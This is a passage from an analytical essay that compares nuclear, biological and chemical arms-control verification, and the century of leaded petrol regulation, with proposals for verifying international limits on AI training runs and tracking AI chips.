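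Their model has one state that might arm in secret and another that watches it. Suppose a secret programme has a chance *p* of succeeding in a given period, and the other state has a chance *t* of detecting it if it hasn't yet succeeded. The programme costs *c*. Success would leave the cheat better off by *G* than if it were facing punishment, and the agreement saves the two states *S* in total. Leaving out the small discount for time, an agreement can deter cheating only if

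[*p* + *t*(1 − *p*)] × *S* ≥ *pG* − *c*

The left side is the chance that the cheating is detected, multiplied by the most the cheat could lose when the agreement ends. The right side is the expected gain from cheating. If *p* is 0.1, *S* is 10, *G* is 60 and *c* is 1, then *t* has to be at least about 0.44. If satellites alone can achieve that, the states need no inspectors. If satellites achieve only 0.3, inspectors have to make up the difference. Suppose that once *t* passes 0.4, the inspectors have learned so much that their government would do better by attacking. Then no level of inspection satisfies both states. If the threshold were 0.6 instead, any level between 0.44 and 0.6 would work.

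Without the military risk, the two states in the model could always reach an agreement, however tempting it was to cheat, because the state under suspicion could let inspectors see everything.

Coe and Vaynman test the argument on three arms rivalries.

| Arms | Could rivals monitor them without inspectors? | What inspection threatened to expose | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Large warships between the world wars** | Yes, because shipyards built them in the open over several years | Nothing, since no one needed it | Naval treaties |
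| **Air and land forces in the same period** | No, because states could quickly convert civilian aircraft and call up conscripts | Britain's low stocks of war material and American defences in the Philippines | No agreement |
| **Iraq's weapons programmes, 1990 to 2003** | No | Saddam Hussein's palaces and personal security | War |
| **Missiles in fixed silos, 1972** | Yes, by satellite | Nothing, since no one needed it | SALT I treaty |
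| **Intermediate-range missiles, 1980 to 1983** | No, because mobile launchers could move at night | Missile factories and stealth technology | No agreement |
| **Intermediate-range missiles, 1985 to 1987** | No | Much less, under new procedures | Treaty with inspectors |

Iraq had suspended its banned programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. American officials took this as a sign that it was hiding weapons. But the United States was trying to help Saddam Hussein's opponents overthrow him, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. To be sure that Iraq had disarmed, inspectors would have had to search the palaces where he lived and question staff in the office that handled both weapons concealment and his bodyguards. On this account, he obstructed them to protect his life and his regime.

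The two rounds of missile talks come closest to an experiment, because both concerned the same weapons. In the first round the United States proposed inspections "anytime anywhere", then realised that it could not itself accept Soviet inspectors on those terms. In the second it proposed access to a single production site, with a sensor that would show whether a missile leaving the plant was of the banned type without revealing the design of the others. Mikhail Gorbachev had also come to power in 1985, and the Soviet leadership had concluded that its generals opposed inspection more to hide waste and incompetence than to protect military strength. The new procedures made an agreement easier, but Gorbachev's willingness to overrule his generals may have mattered as much.

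Coe and Vaynman note that these three rivalries account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries. That figure measures how large the rivalries were, but not how much of the spending better inspection could have prevented.

Coe and Vaynman do not discuss the test ban in their main text, but it fits their argument. The superpowers could agree to ban only the tests that they could monitor from outside, without inspectors. Military secrecy alone does not easily explain the gap between three inspections and seven, since both governments had accepted some inspectors in principle. The political scientist Nancy Gallagher, whose history of verification Daley draws on, puts more weight on domestic politics. President Kennedy needed two-thirds of the Senate for any treaty, and opponents of a complete ban could argue that any chance of a hidden test in a cavity made it unverifiable.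 Coe and Vaynman reply that such opponents have influence only because the other side refuses the inspections that would satisfy them. Both explanations probably apply to 1963, with Soviet fear of espionage keeping the number of inspections low and American politics keeping the demand high.

### Declaring large AI training runs

Daley applies this history to a hypothetical agreement between the United States and China. Each would declare in advance any AI training run that used more than a set amount of computation on specified chips, and neither would allow an undeclared or unmonitored run above that threshold. Both could still build whatever models they liked, so the agreement would be more modest than a limit on capability. It would give each side warning of what the other was doing.

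National law would require AI laboratories, cloud providers and operators of large computing clusters to keep records that they couldn't alter without leaving a trace. A technical secretariat run by both countries would receive narrowly defined reports of chip use. It would compare these reports with chip inventories and other evidence, and ask for access to a site if something looked wrong.

Large training runs are fairly visible because they need thousands of advanced chips, along with power, cooling and networking. But the same cluster may also be used for commercial work, intelligence analysis and military research. To check the size of a declared run, monitors might want to know how the chips are connected, how busy they are, what traffic passes between them and what the training job consists of. From this they could learn how quickly a country can mobilise its computing power, where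 its bottlenecks lie, which sites are used for national-security work and how a leading laboratory organises its training. Even a series of bare compliance reports could reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments. AI would make such inferences easier, and a government would have to consider what a rival might extract from stored data using future systems.

Daley expects these problems to make one another worse. A government that fears spying will restrict the data it shares, which gives the other side more doubts about compliance. Domestic opponents of the agreement then use those doubts to demand a higher standard of proof, and meeting that standard requires more access, which revives the fear of spying. Daley proposes monitoring channels that separate evidence of compliance from everything else and let the inspected country check what the monitors collected, kept and passed on. He concedes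 that nobody knows whether this would work against a hostile state.

The missile inspectors of 1987 could tell banned missiles from permitted ones by their neutron readings. Help Net Security notes that a model's code and weights, the numbers that determine how it responds, give no comparable sign of how it will behave. A treaty would therefore have to measure computation as a stand-in for capability. As training methods improve, a training run below the treaty's computation threshold could produce a model that the threshold was meant to catch. Developers can also make a finished model more capable without retraining it, by letting it compute for longer when it answers.

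Some proposals would require much more disclosure. Article IV of one draft AI treaty would ban training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> operations and require advance reports to an international body, including all the training code, for any run between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup>. This would make compliance easier to check but also reveal some of the information that laboratories and governments most want to protect.

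Daley's agreement also depends on both countries wanting warning more than secrecy. If one of them expects a lead in AI to become permanent, it has little reason to reveal its progress, much as American officials in 1946 who expected a long atomic monopoly saw little need to compromise. Monitors could also discover an illegal run too late to prevent it, after the developer has trained and copied the model.

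Baker is more hopeful about verification itself. The strongest system in each of the three kinds of nuclear treaty he studied has had no known major failure, though earlier, weaker systems missed serious violations. States have also accepted intrusive measures. Nearly all of them disclosed the locations of their nuclear energy facilities, and the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. For AI, he considers rules on training that monitors would check through mechanisms built into the chips. He concludes that the foreseeable difficulties would be no worse than those nuclear inspectors overcame, provided that engineers first develop secure, affordable ways to inspect chips without exposing what runs on them. He recommends starting with a limited system that governments can extend, because the strongest nuclear systems all grew out of weaker ones.

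Coe and Vaynman's argument exposes a weakness in Baker's evidence. If states sign only the treaties whose inspections they can tolerate, those treaties will make inspection look more workable than it generally is. Each difficulty Baker lists was manageable in at least one nuclear agreement, but an AI agreement might face all of them at once. He acknowledges that states would probably not accept verification as burdensome for AI as for nuclear weapons while they give AI security a lower priority. His advice to begin the engineering early is more convincing than his optimism, because that work would be useful even if the first agreement were narrow.

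In *Trust, but P(verify)*, Panda and James McKeon (2026) also urge technical preparation before a political opportunity appears. Both have worked on nuclear weapons policy, and they think AI researchers often confuse two kinds of verification. The IAEA checks that a country's civilian nuclear programme stays civilian, while arms control lets rival states check each other's compliance with negotiated limits. In their view, politics has obstructed nuclear verification more than technical limits have. They advise governments to avoid planning around the worst case and to settle definitions carefully, and they propose an exchange between nuclear and AI experts.

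The test ban is a precedent for starting work on monitoring before a treaty is agreed. An international Group of Scientific Experts spent two decades developing and testing methods that later became part of the 1996 treaty's monitoring system. Daley thinks two decades is too long for AI and suggests short rounds of testing, which each country could begin on its own or through unofficial contacts.

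LaRoche and Panda argue in *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy* (2026) that governing AI at home is more urgent than building international frameworks. An agreement like Daley's would need domestic rules first in any case, because private companies would hold most of the records and only national law could compel the companies to keep them.

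## Nuclear safeguards and the Biological Weapons Convention: a treaty with inspectors and one without

Most governments without nuclear weapons agreed to let foreign inspectors into their nuclear plants under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970. The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972, has no inspectors. Both treaties deal with dual-use technology, which has both peaceful and harmful uses, so comparing them gives some idea of what inspectors add.

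### The bargain of 1968

The NPT let the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China keep their arsenals because they had tested a nuclear weapon before 1967. In return, the treaty obliged them to negotiate towards disarmament in good faith. The other members gave up the right to build nuclear weapons and were promised access to peaceful nuclear technology. Hatz cites an argument by Boudreaux and colleagues that the treaty became possible only once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other's weapons and both wanted to stop other states from getting them.

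The members without nuclear weapons also accepted safeguards, which are the accounting, monitoring and inspection the IAEA uses to check that nobody diverts nuclear material to weapons. Their agreements, as quoted in the IAEA Bulletin, cover the material in "all peaceful nuclear activities" under the state's control. The five nuclear powers have no such duty. They volunteer certain plants for inspection and can withdraw material from safeguards, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*.

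The IAEA cannot punish a violation. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) compared five international security agreements and found that several depend on other bodies for enforcement. IAEA inspectors report to a board of 35 governments, which can refer a case to the United Nations Security Council. The Council can impose sanctions or authorise force, subject to the veto that Baruch had wanted to remove.

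### Counting plutonium

According to *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026), each plant under nuclear safeguards must report the type, quantity, form and location of all its nuclear material, and the IAEA compares the report with data from its own visits. Between visits, seals show whether anyone has opened a container, and cameras record movements. This works well for fuel rods, which inspectors can count, but less well at a reprocessing plant, where operators dissolve spent reactor fuel and separate out the plutonium. The plutonium then moves through pipes and tanks as a liquid, so inspectors have to measure it.

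The IAEA's standard measure is the "significant quantity", roughly the amount of material from which someone might be able to make one bomb. For plutonium this is 8 kg, and the IAEA aims to detect the loss of that much separated plutonium within a month (Lyman 2005, *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran And Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?*). Some critics think the 8 kg figure is much too high. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* repeats a proposal to cut it to about an eighth.

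If a plant handles 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and measures it with an error of 1%, the uncertainty is 80 kg, or ten significant quantities of 8 kg each. These figures are close to those for Japan's Rokkasho plant, where 8 kg is about 0.1% of the plutonium it was designed to handle each year.

Suppose the error has a standard deviation of 80 kg and inspectors will tolerate a 5% chance of a false alarm each year. They then have to ignore any apparent loss below 1.645 × 80, or about 132 kg. If someone steals 8 kg, the chance of an alarm rises only from 5% to about 6%. Inspectors would have a 95% chance of detecting a theft only if it reached 2 × 1.645 × 80, or about 263 kg, which is 33 significant quantities. The physicist Marvin Miller used the same method in 1990 and got 246 kg for Rokkasho.

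Inspectors can also draw up the accounts more often. About 667 kg passes through the plant in a month, so the error in a monthly account falls to 6.7 kg, if we ignore errors in measuring what is still in the tanks. The chance of noticing an 8 kg theft in that month rises to about a third. But a 5% false-alarm rate every month gives a plant with no theft a 46% chance of at least one false alarm a year. A thief could also take two-thirds of a kilogram each month instead, which adds up to 8 kg in a year.

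Inspectors therefore combine the accounts with other evidence. *Lessons Learned in International Safeguards* (Ehinger and Johnson, 2009) traces these methods to a commercial plant at West Valley, New York, where the IAEA first inspected reprocessing in 1969. The plant's customers already had agents there who watched the measurements and sent samples to independent laboratories, because their contracts guaranteed how much material they would get back. The IAEA adopted much of this practice. At a small German plant in Karlsruhe, its inspectors were on duty or on call day and night, and they copied readings for 25 tanks from the plant's own charts. To hide a theft, an operator would have had to falsify several charts consistently. The IAEA also learned to get involved during a plant's design, because it had previously had to fit its equipment into finished buildings.

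Discrepancies have still lasted for years. By 1994, about 69 kg of plutonium was unaccounted for at a fuel factory in Tokai, Japan, which the operator attributed to powder stuck inside the equipment. The operator refused to cut the equipment open until a campaign group publicised the problem, then spent $100 million getting the figure below 10 kg. At Thorp, a British plant under European rather than IAEA inspection, a pipe leaked liquid containing about 190 kg of plutonium for about eight months before anyone noticed. Lyman points out that the plant's material accountants noticed it before its safety staff did.

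### Finding what nobody declared

Iraq had joined the NPT, and inspectors regularly checked the material it declared. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors with much wider powers from the Security Council discovered a large secret programme to enrich uranium for a bomb, some of it at a site the IAEA had been visiting for years. Better measurements at declared plants would not have exposed this programme. The IAEA already had a right to request special inspections elsewhere, but in practice it had checked only what governments declared.

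The Iraq case led to the Additional Protocol of 1997, a supplementary agreement that states can choose to accept. Those that accept it must declare much more, including nuclear research and the manufacture of certain equipment, and inspectors can visit more places at short notice and take samples to check for traces of undeclared work. The protocol also lets the IAEA draw broader conclusions. In its review for 2021, the agency found that all nuclear material remained in peaceful use in 72 countries, according to Hiroshima for Peace. For 45 countries without the protocol, it could say this only about declared material. The protocol came 27 years after the NPT took effect, and the IAEA's head of safeguards has conceded that even these powers will not uncover every secret site.

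North Korea's case shows how little detection can achieve without enforcement. In 1992 inspectors' samples indicated that the country had separated plutonium more often than it admitted. It refused a special inspection, later agreed to freeze its programme, withdrew from the NPT in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. Inspectors had found the discrepancy, but the Security Council did not make North Korea comply.

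An exiled opposition group exposed secret nuclear sites in Iran in 2002. The IAEA confirmed violations and the Security Council imposed sanctions. Under a 2015 deal, Iran limited its nuclear programme and accepted extensive inspections in exchange for sanctions relief. The United States left the deal in 2018, while IAEA reports still showed Iran complying, and Iran then gradually exceeded the limits. In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iran's enrichment plants. Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA, and in November the agency said it had lost track of the country's enriched uranium. Its last estimate before the bombing was that Iran had about 440 kg of uranium enriched to 60%. That amount contains about 265 kg of uranium-235, the isotope needed for bombs, which is more than ten times the 25 kg that the IAEA defines as a significant quantity.

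### The treaty without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons. It took effect in 1975 and had 187 members by 2024. Since 1987 members have been expected to report each year on their laboratories, defence programmes and disease outbreaks, and a support unit of three people helps manage the reports. A member that suspects another of a breach can complain to the UN Security Council, but a permanent member of the Council can veto an investigation of itself.

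The Soviet Union helped draft the convention and then violated it for the rest of its existence. Its secret Biopreparat programme ran from 1973 to 1991 and employed more than 50,000 people, according to Wasil and colleagues. The programme produced anthrax and smallpox in huge quantities and prepared some agents for delivery by intercontinental missile.

In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a Soviet military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The American government suspected a weapons accident but had no right to send anyone to look. American scientists could not visit until after the Soviet Union collapsed. They then mapped the victims and found that most had been in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory on the same day. The accident might have prompted stronger rules, but outsiders could not prove at the time what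 had happened. Western governments learned the scale of the Soviet biological weapons programme from two defectors, Vladimir Pasechnik in 1989 and Ken Alibek in 1992.

Governments began studying verification for the convention in 1991 and later negotiated a protocol, which the United States rejected in 2001. The American ambassador, Donald Mahley, said that a violator could still hide significant work in facilities it did not have to declare. The United States also worried that inspectors would expose companies' trade secrets. Coe and Vaynman found the same conflict between detecting violations and protecting other information in military inspections.

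Wasil and colleagues attribute the failure to detect Biopreparat to the lack of verification. That explanation is less certain given that inspectors visited Iraq for years and missed a secret programme. Still, inspectors with a right to visit Sverdlovsk would at least have had a specific accident to investigate.

### Why one treaty got inspectors

Inspectors under the NPT can track the material needed for a bomb. A bomb takes kilograms of plutonium or enriched uranium, which come from a limited number of large plants and do not multiply. A biologist, by contrast, can grow a dangerous stock from a tiny sample in equipment that vaccine makers also use, then destroy it before an inspector arrives. An inspector who measures every flask in a laboratory learns little about how much the laboratory could produce next month.

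The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1997 is evidence that inspection can work even when an industry is large and mostly peaceful.

| | Nuclear | Chemical | Biological |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Amount needed for a weapon** | Kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium | Often tonnes for military use | A tiny sample, which can multiply |
| **Where the peaceful work happens** | A limited number of specialised plants | Chemical factories in most countries | Hospitals, universities, drug companies and breweries |
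| **International inspectors** | Yes | Yes | No |
| **Best-known violation** | Iraq's secret enrichment programme | Syria's continued use of chemical weapons | Biopreparat |

The chemical inspectorate can visit declared factories, and any member state can request a surprise inspection of another, which cannot refuse. The Biological Weapons Convention has no such inspections, partly because a freezer of samples is easier to hide than tonnes of a chemical. Governments that saw little to gain from biological weapons also had less reason to insist on checking one another. In 1969 President Nixon renounced them without waiting for a treaty, partly because American officials thought them of little military use to a country with nuclear weapons.

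AI has features of both the nuclear and the biological case. Inspectors could in principle find and count the chips that a large training run needs, but the finished model is a file that anyone who has it can copy.

### An "IAEA for AI"

OpenAI's leaders said in 2023 that the world would eventually need "something like an IAEA" for superintelligence, AI far more capable than people. An international authority would oversee AI systems above a threshold of capability or computing power. It would inspect them, require audits, test whether they met safety standards and restrict their deployment, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI's Altman Wants International Body Akin To Nuclear Watchdog IAEA*. Sam Altman repeated the idea in February 2026 at a summit in New Delhi, according to Outlook India's *AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026). That July he called for an international forum led by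 the United States.

Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that the heads of two rival companies wanted other kinds of oversight. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wanted a federal agency that could block a model's release, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind wanted a standards body that industry would fund and government would oversee. Chesterman and Hall (2026), in *We can't wait for an AI crisis before taking action*, argued for a global agency so that a few companies or powerful states would not decide the technology's future alone.

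Altman argues that rival powers have governed dangerous technologies together before, and SiliconANGLE (2026) noted that the IAEA policed civilian nuclear energy even while the superpowers built up their arsenals. The precedent is limited, though, because the IAEA had no power over those arsenals. The leading AI powers, the United States and China, are among the five states that the NPT exempts from compulsory safeguards. An agency that inspected their most advanced AI projects would be doing something the IAEA has never done to them.

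Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, think the differences between nuclear technology and AI outweigh the similarities. They argue that nuclear energy has a clear line between peaceful and military work, since a state can run power stations without enriching uranium to bomb grade or reprocessing plutonium. An AI model that helps chemists design drugs might also help a terrorist make a nerve agent, and it has no separate "mode" for the harmful use. The nuclear line is less clear than they suggest, as Röhrlich pointed out. Japan built its Rokkasho reprocessing plant to recycle fuel for power stations, and Iran calls its enrichment peaceful. Nuclear inspectors can at least check enrichment against a threshold, but nobody has found an equivalent measurement for AI models. The IAEA treats uranium enriched to 20% or more as directly usable in weapons, according to SIPRI, a Swedish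 peace research institute.

Copying is a more serious objection. Reactors, centrifuges and bombs are hard to move across a border unnoticed, but nobody can recall a model once its developer has released it openly. Users can also cheaply remove its safeguards by training it further on harmful material. Supporters of chip controls reply that an agency could act before anyone trains the model. Klyman and Piliero concede that it could, since few countries can make the necessary chips, but expect control to become nearly impossible once a model has been trained. According to Hatz, researchers who favour chip controls accept much the same limit. An agency would have to stop a dangerous model from being trained or stolen, because it could do little about the copies.

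Their point about private companies, which Zaidi and Dafoe also make, is weaker. They count 51 notable AI models built by firms in 2023 and only two built by governments. But nuclear inspectors have worked in commercial plants since West Valley. A state that signs a safeguards agreement has to make its companies comply, and it could take on the same duty for its AI companies.

Klyman and Piliero propose that states restrict what they do with AI instead of trying to contain the technology. They cite the 2015 pledge by Presidents Obama and Xi not to steal intellectual property through cyberattacks, and a Cold War agreement on naval incidents that could be a model for giving notice of large training runs. They also see the Biological Weapons Convention as a possible model, with extra tiers of oversight for the riskiest laboratories. Such agreements are easier to sign because they require less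 access. Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, shows the risk of relying on them when the stakes are high. The Soviet Union kept it secret for about 16 years under a treaty that relied almost entirely on each state's promise to comply.

Krawec examines 24 of the IAEA's verification tools one at a time, which avoids the argument over institutions. A public database of open information about AI projects could begin soon, because it needs nobody's permission. Wider voluntary reporting by developers is somewhat less feasible. She rates a compulsory inventory of data-centre hardware, the closest equivalent to a plutonium list, as the least feasible of the three, because it requires an authority that can demand it. The tools that AI governance could borrow most easily are therefore the ones that depend least on a government's or company's consent to inspection, but they would also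 be the easiest for a determined cheat to evade.

In *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an "IAEA for AI"*, Brundage wants inspectors to have access to chip supply chains and large data centres, but takes Iran as evidence that even this access would not be enough to prevent international crises over AI. The IAEA could tell governments how much uranium Iran had, but those governments still had to decide how much was too much and what to do about it.

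### Counting chips

Chips are easier to account for than plutonium in one respect. They are separate objects with serial numbers, so an inspector can count 100,000 of them in a data centre without a 1% measurement error, much as nuclear inspectors count fuel rods.

Regulators would also need a significant quantity for chips. Suppose they worry about training runs of 10<sup>25</sup> operations, a threshold that often appears in proposals. If a chip can perform 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second and a training run uses 40% of that, about 2,900 chips could finish the run in 100 days. In a country with a million such chips, losing track of 1% would mean 10,000 missing chips, more than three significant quantities. A run a hundred times larger would need about 290,000 chips in the same time and would be much harder to hide.

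Unlike the 8 kg figure for plutonium, this quantity would shrink over time. If better training methods cut the computation needed for a given model tenfold, 290 chips would be enough instead of 2,900. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes that experts regularly revise the threshold, using tests of what models can do. It also proposes a global chip registry, records of each change of ownership, checks on buyers and ways to verify a chip's location after sale.

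Hatz notes that chips give off no radiation for a detector to find. A developer can also use chips without possessing them, by renting time in a data centre abroad. A registry could confirm that every chip was where its owner had declared it without showing who was training a model on it, so inspectors would also need customer records.

AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) argues that AI has no input that suppliers can withhold as effectively as plutonium or enriched uranium. As evidence, it cites reports that smugglers had moved advanced Nvidia chips to China on a large scale despite American export controls. A few firms in Taiwan, the Netherlands and the United States dominate advanced chipmaking, but Chinese companies may catch up, and the controls give them a reason to try. On this view, export controls can delay the spread of the technology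 but cannot stop it.

The events of 2026 support part of this argument. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes the case of Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company and major Nvidia customer accused of helping to supply restricted chips to China. American trade officials investigated it for months and handed the case to the Justice Department in late 2025, but the Commerce Department restricted exports to Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian companies only on 23 November 2026. A week earlier, it had issued an interim rule on renting chips overseas, a practice that had let Chinese developers use restricted chips without importing them.

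The United States had also loosened the controls. In December 2025 the government agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. By May 2026 it had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers. None had shipped by then, and Nvidia later said it had halted H200 shipments to China. On the assumptions above, 880,000 chips would be enough for about 300 training runs of 10<sup>25</sup> operations at once. Legal sales on that scale could matter more than a good deal of smuggling, but there is no reliable count of smuggled chips for comparison.

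This record is better evidence about export controls than about inspection. Nuclear safeguards rest on a bargain in which the state that holds the material agrees to declare it and let inspectors check. China has made no such agreement about chips, and the United States has been trying to trace them through sellers and intermediaries, some of whom profit if the chips reach China. Nobody has tried a registry that buyers' governments had agreed to. In November 2026 Nvidia said it would require some overseas cloud providers to verify where its chips were. That could supply some of the records a registry would need, but Nvidia would be checking its own customers without an independent inspector to check its work.

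## Leaded petrol: a known poison sold for a century, 1921 to 2021

Petrol companies, unlike great powers, have to obey a legislature, so the US Congress could have limited leaded petrol at any time. A prominent scientist warned the public in 1925, two years after sales began, but the first national limit did not come until 1973.

### The refinery deaths and the conference of 1925

In 1921 chemists at General Motors in Dayton, Ohio, discovered that a small amount of tetraethyl lead stopped engines from "knocking", a form of uneven burning that wastes power. Carmakers could then build engines that got more work from each gallon. Alcohol also prevented knocking, but engines needed far more of it, and General Motors could not patent it. Physicians already knew that lead was poisonous, but General Motors and Standard Oil of New Jersey set up the Ethyl Corporation to sell the lead additive.

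In October 1924 workers at a Standard Oil refinery in Bayway, New Jersey, began to hallucinate. Five died, and 80% of those affected had convulsions, according to *Relation of blood lead levels and lead in gasoline*. New York City and several other places banned leaded petrol, and Ethyl suspended sales in May 1925. The deaths showed that the concentrated additive could kill the people who made it, but not what decades of exposure to thin exhaust fumes would do to everyone else.

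Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, was more worried about those fumes. In a speech in April 1925, quoted in *Dynamic Geochemistry of Tetraethyl Lead Dust during the 20th Century*, he predicted that poisoning would develop "so insidiously" that nearly everyone would be using leaded petrol before the government noticed. His prediction is an example of the Collingridge dilemma, which Collingridge described 55 years later.

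The Surgeon General, the head of the federal health service, held a conference on 20 May 1925 and then appointed a committee of scientists. They examined 252 drivers, garage workers and other men in Ohio, and in January 1926 reported no good grounds for a ban. They said that about seven months had been too little time to find a slow poison, and asked for further research at public expense. Congress did not fund it, and sales resumed in 1926.

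### Kehoe's rule

Industry paid for most of the research over the next four decades. Much of it came from Robert Kehoe, Ethyl's medical adviser and the director of a Cincinnati laboratory that General Motors, Ethyl and the chemical company DuPont had financed. Kehoe had said at the 1925 conference that the industry would withdraw the additive if anyone could show an actual danger to the public, but that the decision should rest on facts, not opinions. Under this principle, which became known as Kehoe's rule, the product stayed on sale until someone proved harm.

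This meant that every doubt favoured the seller, although it sounds scientific. The people who needed proof could do little to produce it, because the best-equipped laboratory in the field belonged to a man the industry paid. Proof was difficult even for an independent scientist, because people absorbed lead from food and old paint as well as from the air, and nobody could trace its source once it was in the blood. Kehoe had also found lead in everyone he tested, including villagers in Mexico who lived far from traffic. He concluded that the body was used to some lead, and that amounts below a threshold did no harm.

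### What Patterson and Needleman measured

Clair Patterson, a geochemist at the California Institute of Technology, came to study lead pollution by accident. To work out the age of the Earth from traces of lead in meteorites, he had to build an exceptionally clean laboratory, because lead from the surrounding air kept contaminating his samples. He then found several times more lead in the surface water of the oceans than in deep water. Because the two mix very slowly, most of the lead near the surface must have arrived recently.

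In 1965 Patterson used the amounts of lead in rock, soil and water to estimate how much people had absorbed before lead mining began. His figure was about a hundredth of what the average American carried. Kehoe had compared contaminated people with other contaminated people (his Mexican villagers ate from lead-glazed pots) and had mistaken the typical level for the natural one. Patterson's estimate did not show that anyone was ill, and he had to infer it because he had no uncontaminated people to test. But in 1969 he and two colleagues reported that lead in Greenland's ice had increased about 200-fold since 800 BC, with the steepest rise after 1940.

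Herbert Needleman, a psychiatrist and paediatrician, looked for harm in children who had not been diagnosed with lead poisoning. Blood mostly reflects exposure over the previous few weeks, so he used baby teeth as a longer record, like the scientists who had measured fallout in St Louis. His team collected teeth from 2,146 schoolchildren in two towns near Boston, measured the lead in the dentine, and gave detailed tests to 58 children with high levels and 100 with low levels. The high-lead group averaged 102.1 on an intelligence test and the low-lead group 106.6, after adjustment for differences such as parents' education and intelligence. Teachers, who did not know the lead results, also reported more distraction and disorganisation at each higher level of lead.

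A doctor would not notice a gap of 4.5 points in a single child. But if the average across a population fell from 100 to 95.5 and the spread of scores stayed the same, the share of children scoring below 70 would rise from about 2.3% to 4.5%.

Needleman published the study in 1979, and other researchers soon challenged it. The psychologist Claire Ernhart argued that he had not fully accounted for poverty and parenting, which affect both lead exposure and test scores. In 1983 an expert panel advising the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) concluded that his results neither supported nor refuted the claim that low levels of lead did harm. He reanalysed the data, and the agency accepted his finding. In 1991 Ernhart and another psychologist, Sandra Scarr, accused him of misconduct in selecting children and variables. They had examined his records as expert witnesses for the defence in a pollution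 case. A university hearing cleared him in 1992 and federal investigators reached the same conclusion in 1994, though he had to correct errors in the paper. In *The Case of Deborah Rice* (2008), about another researcher's treatment, Needleman wrote that such attacks were the norm for scientists who find harm in a profitable compound.

The result did not depend on his study alone. In 1994 Stuart Pocock and colleagues reviewed 26 studies and concluded that low-level lead might cause a small deficit, though they warned that other explanations remained possible (cited in *Lead Poisoning and Intelligence*). A later analysis pooled seven studies that had followed children over several years. Ernhart (2006), in *Effects of Lead on IQ in Children*, objected that it too had controlled poorly for social factors, and she also criticised its measure of exposure. Lanphear, Hornung and colleagues (2006),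 in *Lead and IQ in Children*, replied that the investigators, who originally included Ernhart, had agreed on that measure in advance. Scientists were still arguing about the size of the effect ten years after the United States had banned leaded petrol for cars, so under a strict version of Kehoe's rule the fuel might still have been on sale.

### Catalytic converters and a court decision

The Clean Air Act of 1970 let the EPA control any fuel additive whose emissions "will endanger the public health or welfare". Congress had lead in mind. Environmental Law Reporter's *D.C. Circuit Voids EPA Plan to Lower Lead Content of Gasoline* (2011) cites an assurance in the House debate that the government would for the first time have the power to order the removal of lead from petrol.

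The same act required carmakers to cut other exhaust gases sharply, and they planned to do it with catalytic converters. Lead ruins these converters, so the EPA required filling stations to offer some unleaded petrol from July 1974, in time for the new models. General Motors, whose chemists had discovered the additive, now had a commercial reason to want petrol without it.

A separate rule to protect health was harder to get. The EPA proposed one in February 1972, but Hanson, the official who drafted it, struggled to find scientists who would publicly support it, according to *A Personal Perspective on the Initial Federal Health-Based Regulation to Remove Lead*. An environmental group sued, and a court gave the agency 30 days to decide. On 28 November 1973, the EPA ordered refiners to cut lead in stages over five years, to an average of 0.5 grams per gallon across all petrol sold.

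The additive makers and refiners sued, arguing that "will endanger" required proof that lead from petrol caused actual harm on its own. A three-judge panel of the D.C. Circuit struck down the rule in December 1974, but the full court restored it by five votes to four in *Ethyl Corporation v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1976). The majority reasoned that a hurricane can endanger a town and then miss it, so a law against danger allows the EPA to act before any harm occurs. The EPA could also consider lead from petrol as an addition to the lead that people absorbed from other sources.

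Ethyl argued as a fallback that harm must at least be probable. The court rejected this too, because danger depends on severity as well as probability, so a small chance of a great harm can justify a rule. The factory from the start of this history earned 10 a year and did damage of 31. If that damage had only a probability *p* of occurring, running the factory would do more harm than good on average once 31*p* exceeded 10, or *p* exceeded about 32%. A regulator who had to show that harm was probable would have to wait until the probability reached 50%, and one bound by Kehoe's rule would have to wait for near certainty. If the possible damage were ten times larger, a probability of just over 3% would be enough. The court did not prescribe this formula, but its reasoning is consistent with it.

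The judges' opinion did not reflect Patterson's findings. It stated that everyone had between 10 and 40 micrograms of lead per 100 grams of blood, even people who lived where the air contained almost none. The lower figure was dozens of times Patterson's estimate of the natural level. The EPA won because the law no longer required it to settle that question first.

### Trading lead rights

About 90% of American petrol still contained lead when the court ruled, because most cars on the road predated the converter. The 1973 rule also limited only the average across all petrol, so a refiner whose output was half unleaded could put a full gram per gallon into the other half. In 1982 the EPA switched to a limit of 1.1 grams per gallon of leaded petrol. In March 1985 it cut this to 0.5 grams from July and 0.1 grams from January 1986. The EPA Journal's *Phasing Down Lead in Gasoline* (1985) explained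 that the agency acted partly because many drivers were putting leaded fuel into cars built for unleaded.

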